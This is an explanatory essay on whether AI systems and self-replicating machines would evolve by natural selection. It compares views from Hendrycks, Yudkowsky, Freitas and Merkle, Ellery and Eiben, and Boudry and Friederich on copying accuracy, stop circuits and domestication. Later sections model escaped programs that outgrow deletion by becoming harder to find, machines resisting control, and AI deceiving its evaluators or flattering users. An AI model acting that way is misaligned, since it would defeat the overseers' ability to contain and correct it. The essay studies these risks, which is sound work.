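Szathmáry has warned that evolvable AI could bring a new "major transition" in evolution. In a 1995 book, he and John Maynard Smith introduced the term for a small number of events that made life more complex and changed how it stores and transmits information. Separate genes joined to form chromosomes, microbes merged into the first eukaryotic cells, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that such a transition also produced humans.

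The article *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates major evolutionary transitions into two kinds. Some change only how information is passed on, while others also create a new, larger unit of selection. A liver cell, for instance, descends from organisms that once reproduced on their own, but its future now depends on whether the whole animal has offspring.

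AI that inherits, varies and multiplies would be a transition of the broader kind, because hereditary information would be stored and passed on outside living cells, by means other than DNA or human culture. It would be a transition of the narrower kind only if AI systems, or people and AI systems together, became a unit that reproduces as a whole. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might replace humans or at least dominate them. That could happen without any new unit, just as one species can drive out another without merging with it. To prevent either outcome, the press release recommends "absolute and complete" centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

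### Whether selection would be the strongest force

Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect that artificial lineages will meet the conditions for natural selection, as do Müller and colleagues. But Hendrycks's examples of things that meet them also include languages, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. Car designs vary, new models resemble old ones, and some sell better than others. Yet cars have airbags because engineers invented them and laws in many countries led manufacturers to fit them. To predict that AI will be selfish, we need to know both that selection is happening and that it is strong compared with everything else that affects how selfish AI is.

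The Price equation separates change caused by selection from change caused by other influences, such as deliberate redesign. Suppose that AI assistants flatter their users in some share of their answers, and that this share varies between assistants with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its variance is 0.1² = 0.01. Users like flattery, so an assistant that flatters 10 points more than average has a relative fitness 0.05 higher, a slope of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The selection term is the variance times the slope, or 0.005. With no other influence, flattery rises by half a percentage point per generation.

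All of Lewontin's conditions hold here, but they say nothing about the transmission term, which depends on what developers do to each new version.

| What developers do to each new version | Selection | Transmission | Change in flattery, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy it faithfully | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Train away 2 points of flattery | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Try to, but miss most of it | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
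| Add 2 points because flattery sells | +0.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 |

Selection is equally strong in every row, but flattery falls in one. Flattery rises fastest in the last row, where redesign accounts for four-fifths of the increase.

In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It adds that the variation must be retained "without developmental bias", meaning that offspring must not differ from their parents in any consistent direction. The transmission term is then roughly zero. DNA comes close to meeting this requirement, but a developer who pushes every version the same way does not.

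According to the same appendix, anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible must show either that it won't occur at all, or that adaptation will be slow, there won't be many different agents, and there won't be much competition. Having few different agents would reduce the variance, and having little competition would flatten the slope. But the list leaves out transmission, and in the second row of the table, redesign outweighs selection even though agents differ and compete as much as before.

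A better answer, from Hendrycks, is that developers don't choose freely. If a company adds flattery because its users would otherwise leave, he would attribute the choice to competition. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and says that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". By this report's definitions, a developer who adds flattery because they predict it will sell is redesigning the product, though under pressure. Hendrycks's conclusion could still be right, because flattery increases either way. But redesign can change direction as soon as the developer's reasons change. A law that binds every competitor might turn the last row into the second within a generation, even if users' preferences stayed the same. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection,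 but he doesn't expect it by default.

Whether a change counts as selection can also depend on what counts as a lineage, so a claim that selection is the dominant force needs to specify this. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. If the lineage is the code, this is selection, because Chrome's code left more copies. If the lineage is each company's product, it is transmission, because Microsoft replaced most of what its browser had inherited.

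The idea that learning and design only make evolution faster has a similar weakness. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea in a mathematical model. In each generation, only one of two actions succeeds, and it is the same one for every individual. Individuals that chose it have offspring, and the others have none. A lineage whose members all choose the same action eventually dies out, so the best strategy is to divide them between the two actions in proportion to each action's chance of success.

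Suppose the odds used to be even, but the first action now succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A lineage that splits 80–20 has an advantage over one that still splits 50–50. Its average logarithmic growth is higher by

Δ = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

per generation. If only one individual in a million belongs to the better lineage at first, natural selection needs roughly ln(1,000,000)/0.193, or about 72 generations, to make it common.

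Suppose the members of the other lineage learn and their offspring inherit the result. If they close half of the remaining gap in each generation, they go from 50–50 to 65–35, then to about 73–27, and after four generations they have regained more than 99 per cent of the lost growth. This works even if nobody had the right behaviour at the start. As the two lineages become more alike, selection has less difference to act on. Lo and Zhao conclude that learning determines the long-run speed, although selection never stops. In this example, if learning closes less than about 18 per cent of the gap per generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run, because learning reduces the differences that selection acts on.

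The model assumes that learning leads to the behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest. Lo and Zhao also consider learning that leads to behaviour that is worse for growth. More search then brings a lineage to that behaviour sooner, and natural selection can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly. Honesty or obedience might also be bad for growth. Hendrycks worries about the case where people keep training machines towards behaviour that slows their spread, and some lineages escape the training. Selection then doesn't fade, because it keeps favouring the lineages that escaped.

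Selection can also outweigh transmission when nobody corrects its effects, and it can do harm without favouring a selfish trait. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) replaced bankrupt language-model agents with altered copies of successful ones. When the market charged for the length of answers, accuracy in arithmetic fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although nothing rewarded mistakes. Without selection, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant, but if it was real, the alterations tended to improve accuracy and selection for short answers more than cancelled the improvement.

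## The view that machines need not evolve at all

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market could evolve because the researchers altered every copy they made of a successful agent. If the copies had been exact, selection could have acted only on the differences that the agents started with, and those would soon have run out. A designer of self-replicating machines might aim for exact copies to keep the machines from continuing to evolve.

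### Yudkowsky's conditions

Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely. He wrote that getting rid of it would be like getting rid of gravitation, because selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors pass on their characteristics. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that this pressure can be too weak to produce anything complicated.

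His test is whether selection could build a complex adaptation such as an eye, in which many parts depend on one another. A gene that is useful only alongside another gene can't spread until the other has become common. By his figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading and, if it does, takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Ten such steps, one after another, would take almost 8,000 generations, even with no wait for the next useful mutation.

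Selection can add up over such a span only under conditions that Metzger left out. The machines must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how many copies they leave, and the same characteristics must stay helpful for many generations. Distant descendants must still inherit those characteristics accurately. A large share of the population must be newly made at frequent intervals, because better machines can't take over if the old ones aren't replaced. New variants must also keep appearing.

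### Corporations

Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies. But as Yudkowsky points out, a company's character depends largely on its senior people, and they can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company barely resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection among its remote ancestors has had almost no effect on it.

Imperfect inheritance limits how much change selection can accumulate. Suppose bankruptcies among wasteful companies raise average thrift by one point in each generation, and spin-offs keep only half of their parents' lead over the original average. The first survivors are 1 point ahead, and their spin-offs are half a point ahead. Selection adds another point, so the next survivors are 1.5 points ahead, followed by 1.75 and 1.875 in later generations. The lead never reaches 2 points. In general, if offspring keep a fraction r of the lead, selection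 can accumulate at most 1/(1 − r) generations' worth of change, which is ten generations' worth when r = 0.9. Cells copy DNA with about one error per hundred million bases, so for a trait that depends on a single base, the limit is about a hundred million generations' worth.

Bankruptcy helps explain why existing companies are fairly competent. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that exploded soon after they formed. Stars don't pass on their longevity, so nobody expects later stars to contain machinery for burning longer. He attributes the elaborate features of companies mainly to people, whose plans may contain a thousand bits of information, or a thousand yes-or-no choices. Bankruptcy adds only a few bits, and even keeping the best of a thousand companies would add about ten.

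Some readers objected that business methods spread without any company having offspring. One cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan as what selection acts on. Another doubted that people copy such plans accurately enough. That doubt seems right for a management style, but less so for a restaurant chain that opens every branch from the same manual. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the lineage consists of companies rather than their methods.

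### Nanodevices

The nanodevice in this argument is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself atom by atom. It could copy its instructions digitally through thousands of generations, so unlike corporations, it would meet the condition of accurate inheritance. Yudkowsky thinks it would fail other conditions for natural selection.

He cites a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, to encrypt the instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the entire decoded text. A copying error then gives the offspring nonsense instructions instead of a slightly different design. As in von Neumann's scheme, ordinary assembly errors aren't inherited.

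Some assembly errors might reproduce themselves anyway, but Yudkowsky expects them to make little difference to how fast a device copies itself. In his example, most devices make a copy every 1,000 seconds and a variant does so every 999.99999 seconds. The variant would need a hundred million generations, or about 3,200 years, to get one doubling ahead of the others. But a single device could multiply into about 10⁸⁰ devices, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in 266 doublings, which would take about three days if nothing else slowed the devices down. In that time the variant's share of the population would grow by less than 0.0002 per cent of its starting value.

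Once the material runs out, new devices can only replace old ones that break. Yudkowsky imagines diamond devices that have consumed the Earth, and suggests that less than one generation might pass before the Sun dies.

That last argument assumes the machines are durable. If mining robots wear out after ten years and build their own replacements, they keep producing new generations after their numbers stop growing. A program can restart thousands of times a day, and software is also copied digitally. Programs can therefore easily meet most of Yudkowsky's conditions, and people would have to keep useful variants from arising to prevent them from evolving.

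### How accurate copying has to be

Evolution requires some copying errors, but not too many. Without errors, a population ends up containing only its fittest type, according to *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology*. If there are too many, the fittest type disappears because too few of its offspring are like it.

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this upper limit, called the error threshold, in 1971. Let L be the number of symbols in a description, u the chance of an error in each symbol, and σ the number of offspring that the fittest type leaves for each one that a rival leaves. A copy is free of errors with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. If errors never restore the fittest type, it can hold its place only by leaving more exact copies than a rival leaves offspring. So σe^(−uL) must be greater than 1, and taking logarithms gives:

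uL < ln σ

If a machine has a description of 1,000 symbols and leaves twice as many offspring as any rival, the error rate per symbol must stay below about one in 1,440, since ln 2 is about 0.69. At one in 2,000, 61 per cent of copies are exact. The machine then leaves 1.21 exact copies for every offspring of a rival, and its type settles at about 21 per cent of the population. At one in 1,000, only 37 per cent of copies are exact, the machine leaves 0.74 exact copies for every offspring of a rival, and its type dies out. The maximum description length depends on the logarithm of the machine's advantage, so leaving ten times as many offspring as a rival, instead of twice as many, would allow a description only about 3.3 times as long at the same error rate.

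*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) uses a model of two types to show that a population can lose its best design without going extinct. In one example, the fitter type leaves three offspring and the other leaves two, but errors spoil the fitter type's offspring twice as often. When errors spoil half of the fitter type's offspring and a quarter of the other's, both leave 1.5 good ones. At any higher error rate, the less fit type takes over because errors spoil a smaller share of its offspring. The population dies out only when errors spoil more than half of the less fit type's offspring.

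The error threshold was a serious obstacle for early life. *Hypercycle* describes a circular problem known as Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying seems to need proteins, proteins need a long genome to specify them, and only accurate copying can preserve a long genome. An engineer can avoid the paradox by giving the first machine an accurate copier.

### Copying files

If a file holds 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, and a copier makes one error per 10¹⁵ bits, then uL is 0.001 and about one copy in a thousand contains an error. By Eigen's formula, a design needs an advantage of only about 0.1 per cent to survive at that error rate. Digital copying alone therefore doesn't rule out evolution. A million copies would include about a thousand faulty ones, and if one of these worked better, its descendants would inherit the improvement almost every time.

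Checking each copy makes undetected errors far rarer. The parent computes a 256-bit fingerprint from all the bits of the new file, compares it with the original's fingerprint, and copies the file again if they differ. With a good fingerprint function, a randomly corrupted file passes with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷. Only one copy in a thousand has an error to begin with, so the nanodevices would have to make about 10⁸⁰ copies, which would take 266 doublings, before one faulty copy could be expected to pass.

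These figures assume that the checking machinery works. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader asked why encryption was needed when a simple check would do. Another replied that a device with a broken check might still work, but one with a broken decoder couldn't read its instructions. The check might break long after a machine has passed its own test, such as when radiation flips a bit in its memory. If the machine then copies its damaged program instead of a protected original, its descendants will lack a working check too. From then on, errors get through at the raw rate of one copy in a thousand.

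Another reader noted that encryption puts a device at a disadvantage against one that doesn't have to decode its instructions, and that it prevents the device from adapting to pathogens or a changing environment. The reader expected these disadvantages to lead people eventually to build nanodevices that do evolve.

A fingerprint also doesn't stop deliberate changes, because anyone who can edit the original can compute a new fingerprint for it. A digital signature is stronger, because only the holder of a secret key could sign a new design, and robots could refuse to build from any unsigned file. But the holder might sign a bad design, and a program that learns may store what it has learned outside the signed file.

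*evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that computers can easily correct copying errors but argues that machine learning necessarily produces new code anyway. If copies include that code, accurate copying makes selection more effective, because each altered version passes on its changes intact. The calculation also covers only bit-for-bit copying, not a language model that rewrites its instructions in its own words for its successor.

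### Designs that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle think replicators meant for manufacturing should not be able to evolve, and they would prevent it mainly by suppressing variation. One of their safeguards is to leave out sex. Merkle had argued in 1989 that designers should not build anything like the exchange of DNA into machines, because it is critical to the ability of even bacteria to evolve. He and Freitas would also prevent replicators of different kinds from exchanging instructions. A replicator whose checksum was wrong would stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself.

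The form of a machine's description also affects how readily it can evolve. Freitas and Merkle note that von Neumann thought it better to list the steps of construction, as in a recipe, than to list the parts and how they fit together, as in a blueprint. An error in an early step of a recipe can change the whole machine, while an error in a late step may only adjust a detail. Errors in a recipe can therefore produce changes of many sizes for selection to act on, which gives a designer who wants to prevent evolution a reason to use a blueprint.

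Von Neumann's constructor could also build any machine from a description. Freitas and Merkle think a safe replicator doesn't need this ability. Its clamps might fit only standard parts, for instance, so if a copying error specified a longer arm, the machine couldn't build it.

They also want designs in which small changes are reliably fatal. Yudkowsky, whom they quote, explains that every living species descends from ancestors that changed in small steps and worked at each step, so organisms tolerate many small changes. Engineers' designs tend not to, because an engineer can go straight to a design that is far from any other working one, and a random error is unlikely to turn it into another working design. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, concluded that building a self-replicating machine of this kind needn't mean building one that can evolve, which would be "a distinct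 and challenging goal".

Someone would have to test this for each design. Yudkowsky asks whether the designers have audited a design against the likely mutations. Even a million-bit description has a million possible single-bit changes and about 500 billion pairs of them. A design produced by an evolutionary algorithm would be less well protected, because the algorithm found it through the same kind of small changes that copying errors make.

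A self-replicating machine could also work without carrying its own building instructions. In a broadcast architecture, operators send it the instructions from outside. The machine then has no inherited instructions that a copying error could alter, and the operators can stop replication by ending the transmission.

Freitas and Merkle think limited evolution can be safe. They describe simulated robots whose control programs evolved along with features such as body size and the number and position of sensors. Evolution could change only the features the designer had foreseen. They admit that it is tempting to allow more, since evolvable hardware would probably develop new abilities faster than centrally planned machinery.

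### One mutation may be enough

Yudkowsky's conditions apply to complex adaptations, but a lineage can become dangerous without evolving any. A commenter on his post imagined nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit makes them stop. If a mutation disables that circuit in one nanobot, its descendants keep multiplying without needing any further improvement.

Suppose the nanobots stop copying themselves after 20 doublings, when there are about a million of them, and one copy in a hundred million has a broken stop circuit but otherwise works. The chance that such a nanobot appears is then about 1 per cent. It has no advantage while the others are still copying themselves. Once they stop, only it and its descendants continue, and after another 40 doublings there are about a trillion of them.

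Breaking a stop circuit is easier than building an eye, since cutting any one of a hundred wires may disable it. Adding a second circuit that fails just as rarely, and independently of the first, would reduce the chance of an escape to about two in a billion. That figure doesn't hold if one design flaw can disable both circuits. It may be safer to let a nanobot copy itself only while it receives a signal instead, so that most failures prevent copying.

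Selection in a single step doesn't need a mutation. In the commenter's other example, a type of space colonizer that uses up shared resources is present from the start, though very rare, and eventually dominates the frontier.

### Errors outside the description

Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, pointed out an exception to the rule that construction errors aren't inherited. A badly built arm may make the same mistake when it builds the next machine's arm, even if the blueprint is unchanged. He called this "physical mutation". Yudkowsky compares it to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change to DNA.

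Many copying errors would shrink or grow with each generation. If an arm that is 8 millimetres out of line builds one that is 4 millimetres out, and the error keeps halving, it is less than a hundredth of a millimetre after ten generations. If each arm is worse than the last, the arms soon stop working. Selection can build on an error only if each generation copies it almost exactly. A missing atom might be copied this way if its absence makes the arm leave out the same atom when it builds another.

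Yudkowsky's answer, that such errors would hardly affect the rate of copying, is less convincing for large machines. A faulty gauge could lead a robot to skip a slow polishing step and so make 5 per cent more copies than the others. The robot might then pass on the fault by setting its offspring's gauges to match its own. If the offspring kept the fault exactly, a line that began as one robot in a million would outnumber the rest after about 280 generations. The remedy is to check every new gauge against a standard that no robot made.

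*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* extends the argument to all the hardware of "fully autonomous AI", meaning AI that could keep itself going without people. Parts of such a system wear out, and other parts have to make their replacements. No two parts are physically identical, and the essay argues that some of the differences will help parts survive or get reproduced. Correcting errors in the software doesn't remove these differences. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, Remmelt (2025) argues that a control program acts only through digital processing and the hardware that runs it, whereas evolution acts through every interaction between the system's parts and their surroundings.

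According to the essay, anyone who denies that such a system would evolve must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has even a slight advantage. But Yudkowsky asked how much selection there would be, and a slight advantage may add up to very little. For an advantage to accumulate, a new part must also resemble the part that produced it. A flaw in a chip that controls a factory won't usually reappear in the chips the factory makes. If only a thousandth of a difference carries over (r = 0.001), the formula 1/(1 − r) gives a ceiling of 1.001 generations' worth of selection, however many generations go by.

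Another objection in the essay is that a variant's advantage isn't fixed, as calculations like Yudkowsky's 3 per cent assume. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious illness, and the protection is useless where there is no malaria. The criticism is fair, but a changing advantage also makes cumulative selection harder, because a trait that helps in one generation and harms in the next doesn't build up. According to the essay, selection would keep whatever has worked across many situations. For that to happen, the hardware would need to contain differences that help in many situations and carry over from part to part.

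### A self-copying machine on the Moon

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben consider these choices for a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from local materials and then build infrastructure there. It would print its own electric motors and use vacuum tubes for its electronics, because the tubes need only a few materials. If each machine produced two more per generation, there would be about two million after 13 generations. Building all the machines in a central factory would be the most thorough safeguard, but they reject this as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication.

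Ellery and Eiben's main safeguard against evolution is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a machine can repair a damaged description. The simplest code stores several copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a vote among three copies fails about three times in 10¹², and a vote among five about once in 10¹⁷. Ellery and Eiben suggest combining five copies with several layers of more efficient codes, like those that spacecraft use.

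For a description of a million bits and a population of two million machines, the error rates they discuss would have these results:

| Error rate per bit | How Ellery and Eiben describe it | Average new errors per copy | New errors in two million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Typical of spacecraft communications | 1 | 2 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | Routinely achievable in space systems | 0.001 | 2,000 |
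| 10⁻¹⁵ | Desirable | 0.000000001 | 0.002 |

At the lowest rate, the chance of even one error in the whole population is only about 0.2 per cent. A counter could also limit the number of generations, much as the shortening ends of chromosomes limit how often many human cells can divide. The counter has the same weakness as the nanobots' stop circuit, so Ellery and Eiben suggest storing it redundantly.

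A self-replicating machine could be built from a description in which every possible mutation prevents further copying. This has happened in Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, so a replicator isn't necessarily able to evolve. Engineers might be able to design machines so that any mutation stops them from copying themselves.

Learning is harder to rule out. Ellery and Eiben would set the connection strengths in each machine's neural network beforehand and keep them fixed. The machines could receive messages but not send any to one another. But printed circuits vary slightly, so each network needs some adjustment to the circuit it runs on. A machine that can make that adjustment can to some degree change its own behaviour.

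If these measures failed, people could withhold supplies. The machines would need salt from Earth to make certain magnets for their motors, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from central stores near the lunar south pole. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars and that central depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew. Unless copying is very accurate, rationing salt could also help machines that need less of it to spread, because they can leave more copies when it is short.

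Ellery and Eiben doubt that error correction would stop evolution permanently. If the population outgrew its generation limit, copying errors would eventually appear, and error correction would only have slowed evolution.

Ellery and Eiben also consider letting the machines evolve and steering the process. Eiben's EvoSphere concept allows robot designs to mix freely, but a single production centre builds all the robots, and people can shut it down. Lunar machines that build one another would instead need some internal measure of success to direct their evolution, and Ellery and Eiben leave open how to provide one. They doubt that such a measure would give people full control. They write that "partial control is no control", and consider partial control even more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. Error-correcting codes also offer only partial control, but withholding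 salt would stop even an evolved machine, provided it still needed salt.

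## The view that people will breed machines as they breed animals

The robots in Eiben's concept are rather like farm animals, because people control the centre that builds them. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people already have this kind of control over AI. They conclude that Hendrycks hasn't shown that selection will make AI selfish.

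Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But the conditions apply regardless of who or what decides which variants multiply, so wolves in a forest and dogs in a kennel both satisfy them. Hendrycks ignores this difference because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or don't let them breed, and many breeds are meek and obedient.

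Suppose a tenth of wolves and a tenth of dogs are aggressive, and they always pass the trait on to their young. If aggressive wolves leave 20 per cent more offspring than other wolves, their share rises to 11.8 per cent in one generation. If a breeder keeps half of the aggressive dogs from breeding, their share falls to 5.3 per cent. Variation and inheritance are the same in both cases, but the breeder makes the selection term in the Price equation negative instead of positive.

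Boudry and Friederich also think it is misleading to call genes "selfish" when people do the breeding. In their view, it is technically correct to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by giving the dog floppy ears, but the breeders' tastes already explain the ears.

### Darwinian spaces

Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose stricter conditions Hendrycks gives in his appendix, offers a way to grade such cases. In his 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection. He then places populations in a space with several dimensions, which runs from paradigm cases to marginal ones. As Boudry and Friederich describe it, a paradigm case has these features:

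- There is plenty of variation.
- Inheritance is accurate, but not so accurate that nothing new appears.
- The fitness landscape is smooth, meaning that similar designs have similar fitness, so a population can improve in small steps.
- Success depends on an individual's own features more than on luck, such as where a seed happens to land.
- Special cells, such as eggs and sperm, do the reproducing.

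In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015), John Matthewson defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is also a core feature. In such competition, one individual's extra offspring leave less room for the offspring of others.

Marginal cases lack some of these features. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate, and an empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without having offspring. The cells of a human body vary, pass their features on to daughter cells and may divide at different rates. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the view that these cells therefore meet the minimal conditions but are not a paradigm case.

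Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI developers borrow from one another, whereas members of paradigm populations inherit from only a few parents. This borrowing tangles the branches of the AI family tree and makes it harder for selection to build on any one of them. The feature they consider most important is how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can influence both which variants arise and which ones spread, but choosing which ones spread has the greater effect. Even if variants arise at random, a breeder who always keeps the tamest animals will end up with tame ones.

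Wild animals, dogs, companies' AI models and escaped software compare as follows:

| | Wild animals | Dogs | Companies' AI models | Escaped software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and mating | Mutation and mating | Mostly planned changes, with some trial and error | None, unless copies change |
| Inheritance | Accurate, from two parents | Accurate, from two parents | From earlier models, including competitors' | Nearly exact, usually from one parent |
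| Typical change | Small | Small | Often large | Depends on how copies change |
| Who decides what reproduces | Nobody | Mostly breeders | Developers, under pressure from customers and the law | Nobody |
| Position in the space | Paradigm case | Near the paradigm, except that people select | Marginal | Marginal at first, nearer the paradigm if copies vary and compete |

Dogs are close to wolves on every row except who decides what reproduces, yet they behave very differently towards people. Escaped software might start further from the paradigm than dogs do and still be more dangerous. A population's overall position in the space therefore doesn't predict how its members will treat people, and to predict that one needs to know who controls their reproduction.

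### Control over reproduction

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they have escaped and choose their own mates again. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard cats as incompletely domesticated.

By this criterion, Boudry and Friederich consider present AI clearly domesticated. Developers may run evolutionary algorithms in the laboratory, and a model may help to improve itself, but people decide which models to release, copy or withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers also try to remove deceitful or power-seeking systems, although this selection may also favour systems that deceive their evaluators.

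A domesticated animal or machine can still be dangerous, because the traits its breeder wanted may harm other people. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

Hendrycks argued mainly that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because governments regulate it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

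Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power. Nuclear safety rules can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than developers understand their models. They don't think this makes selection blind, since people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

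The comparison with airlines works best for harms that customers notice and dislike, such as plane crashes. But users may prefer an assistant that flatters them, and then competition favors the harmful trait even though people decide which assistants to copy. Boudry and Friederich have a good answer to the claim that competition will give machines an instinct for self-preservation, but a weaker one to the claim that it will make machines harmful.

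### Machines that go feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, their copies varied, and they competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would favour those best at surviving and resisting control. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a deliberate version called Robotic Park, where millions of robots fight behind a high wall for control of a factory, and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest, or that AI will escape by accident.

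A similar escape has happened in biology. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes cancers that pass from one animal to another, including one in dogs and one in Tasmanian devils. They descend from cells that escaped the body's controls on division, and they have since evolved as independent lineages.

*Robot Evolution* argues that escaped physical robots that evolve could do damage with only animal-level intelligence, because they have bodies and might cooperate in large numbers, as ants and wasps do. Escaped software depends on computers that people make and power, a weakness that a robot able to build its own replacements wouldn't have. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't become humans' successors unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help and keep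 getting better at it.

Control over reproduction is a matter of degree. Suppose each copy of an escaped program turns into R copies a day, and people find and delete a fraction c of them. The number of copies falls if R(1 − c) is less than 1, which means that c must be greater than

1 − 1/R

If the program doubles daily, people have to delete more than half of the copies each day, or more than 90 per cent if it multiplies tenfold.

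Suppose the number of copies doubles every day, and people delete 60 per cent of them. A population of a million then shrinks by a fifth every day. But if one copy has a change that makes it harder to find, so that people delete only 40 per cent of its descendants, that line grows by a fifth every day. If it survives the first few days, then after 34 days there are about 500 copies of each kind, and the total starts to rise again. Müller and colleagues give the same warning in *Evolvable AI*, where they compare imperfect attempts to contain evolving AI to the overuse of antibiotics, which spreads resistance. Boudry quotes the passage with approval.

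A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral animals differ from wild ones. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because their ancestors were pets. AI bred to be docile might likewise stay fairly docile after escaping. How long the docility lasts depends on the length of a generation. A less docile variant that starts as one in a million, with a 5 per cent advantage, would take about 280 generations to outnumber the rest. That is more than 500 years for dogs, at two years per generation, but about nine months for a program that copies itself daily.

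An AI that escaped human control might also plan its own changes, and Boudry and Friederich don't regard that as blind selection.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues had already criticized the comparison with domestication. They argue that people breed animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animals, but would breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess programs for decades, far beyond any grandmaster, without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about systems that can write and run software.

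They also objected that AI has no single breeder, because anyone can download and alter models whose developers publish the files. Even if the developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one. Medieval farmers also bred crops and dogs without a central programme, and different aims should lead to different kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind. That seems right about the average result, but if a thousand groups each control their own copies, one careless or malicious group is enough to let a self-copying version escape.

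Boudry then made his case, that the danger is real but not close, in a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026, and Boudry answered them in an essay, *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. As AI becomes more complex, they say, evaluators will have to judge it by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures harder to find, and a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. Suppose an assistant does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A laboratory that tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure, and would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day.

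Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for thousands of years. Those breeders did make dogs tame, but a breeder who overlooks a rare fault may have one dangerous litter, whereas a company that overlooks one may have made a million identical copies. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention crops such as potatoes that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

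The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could help AI gain the ability to replicate, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry says language models only appear to deceive. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring if they fool birds, but a language model in use gains no descendants by fooling anyone. That argument only addresses where the behaviour comes from. A false statement can influence a person whether or not the system benefits, and Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

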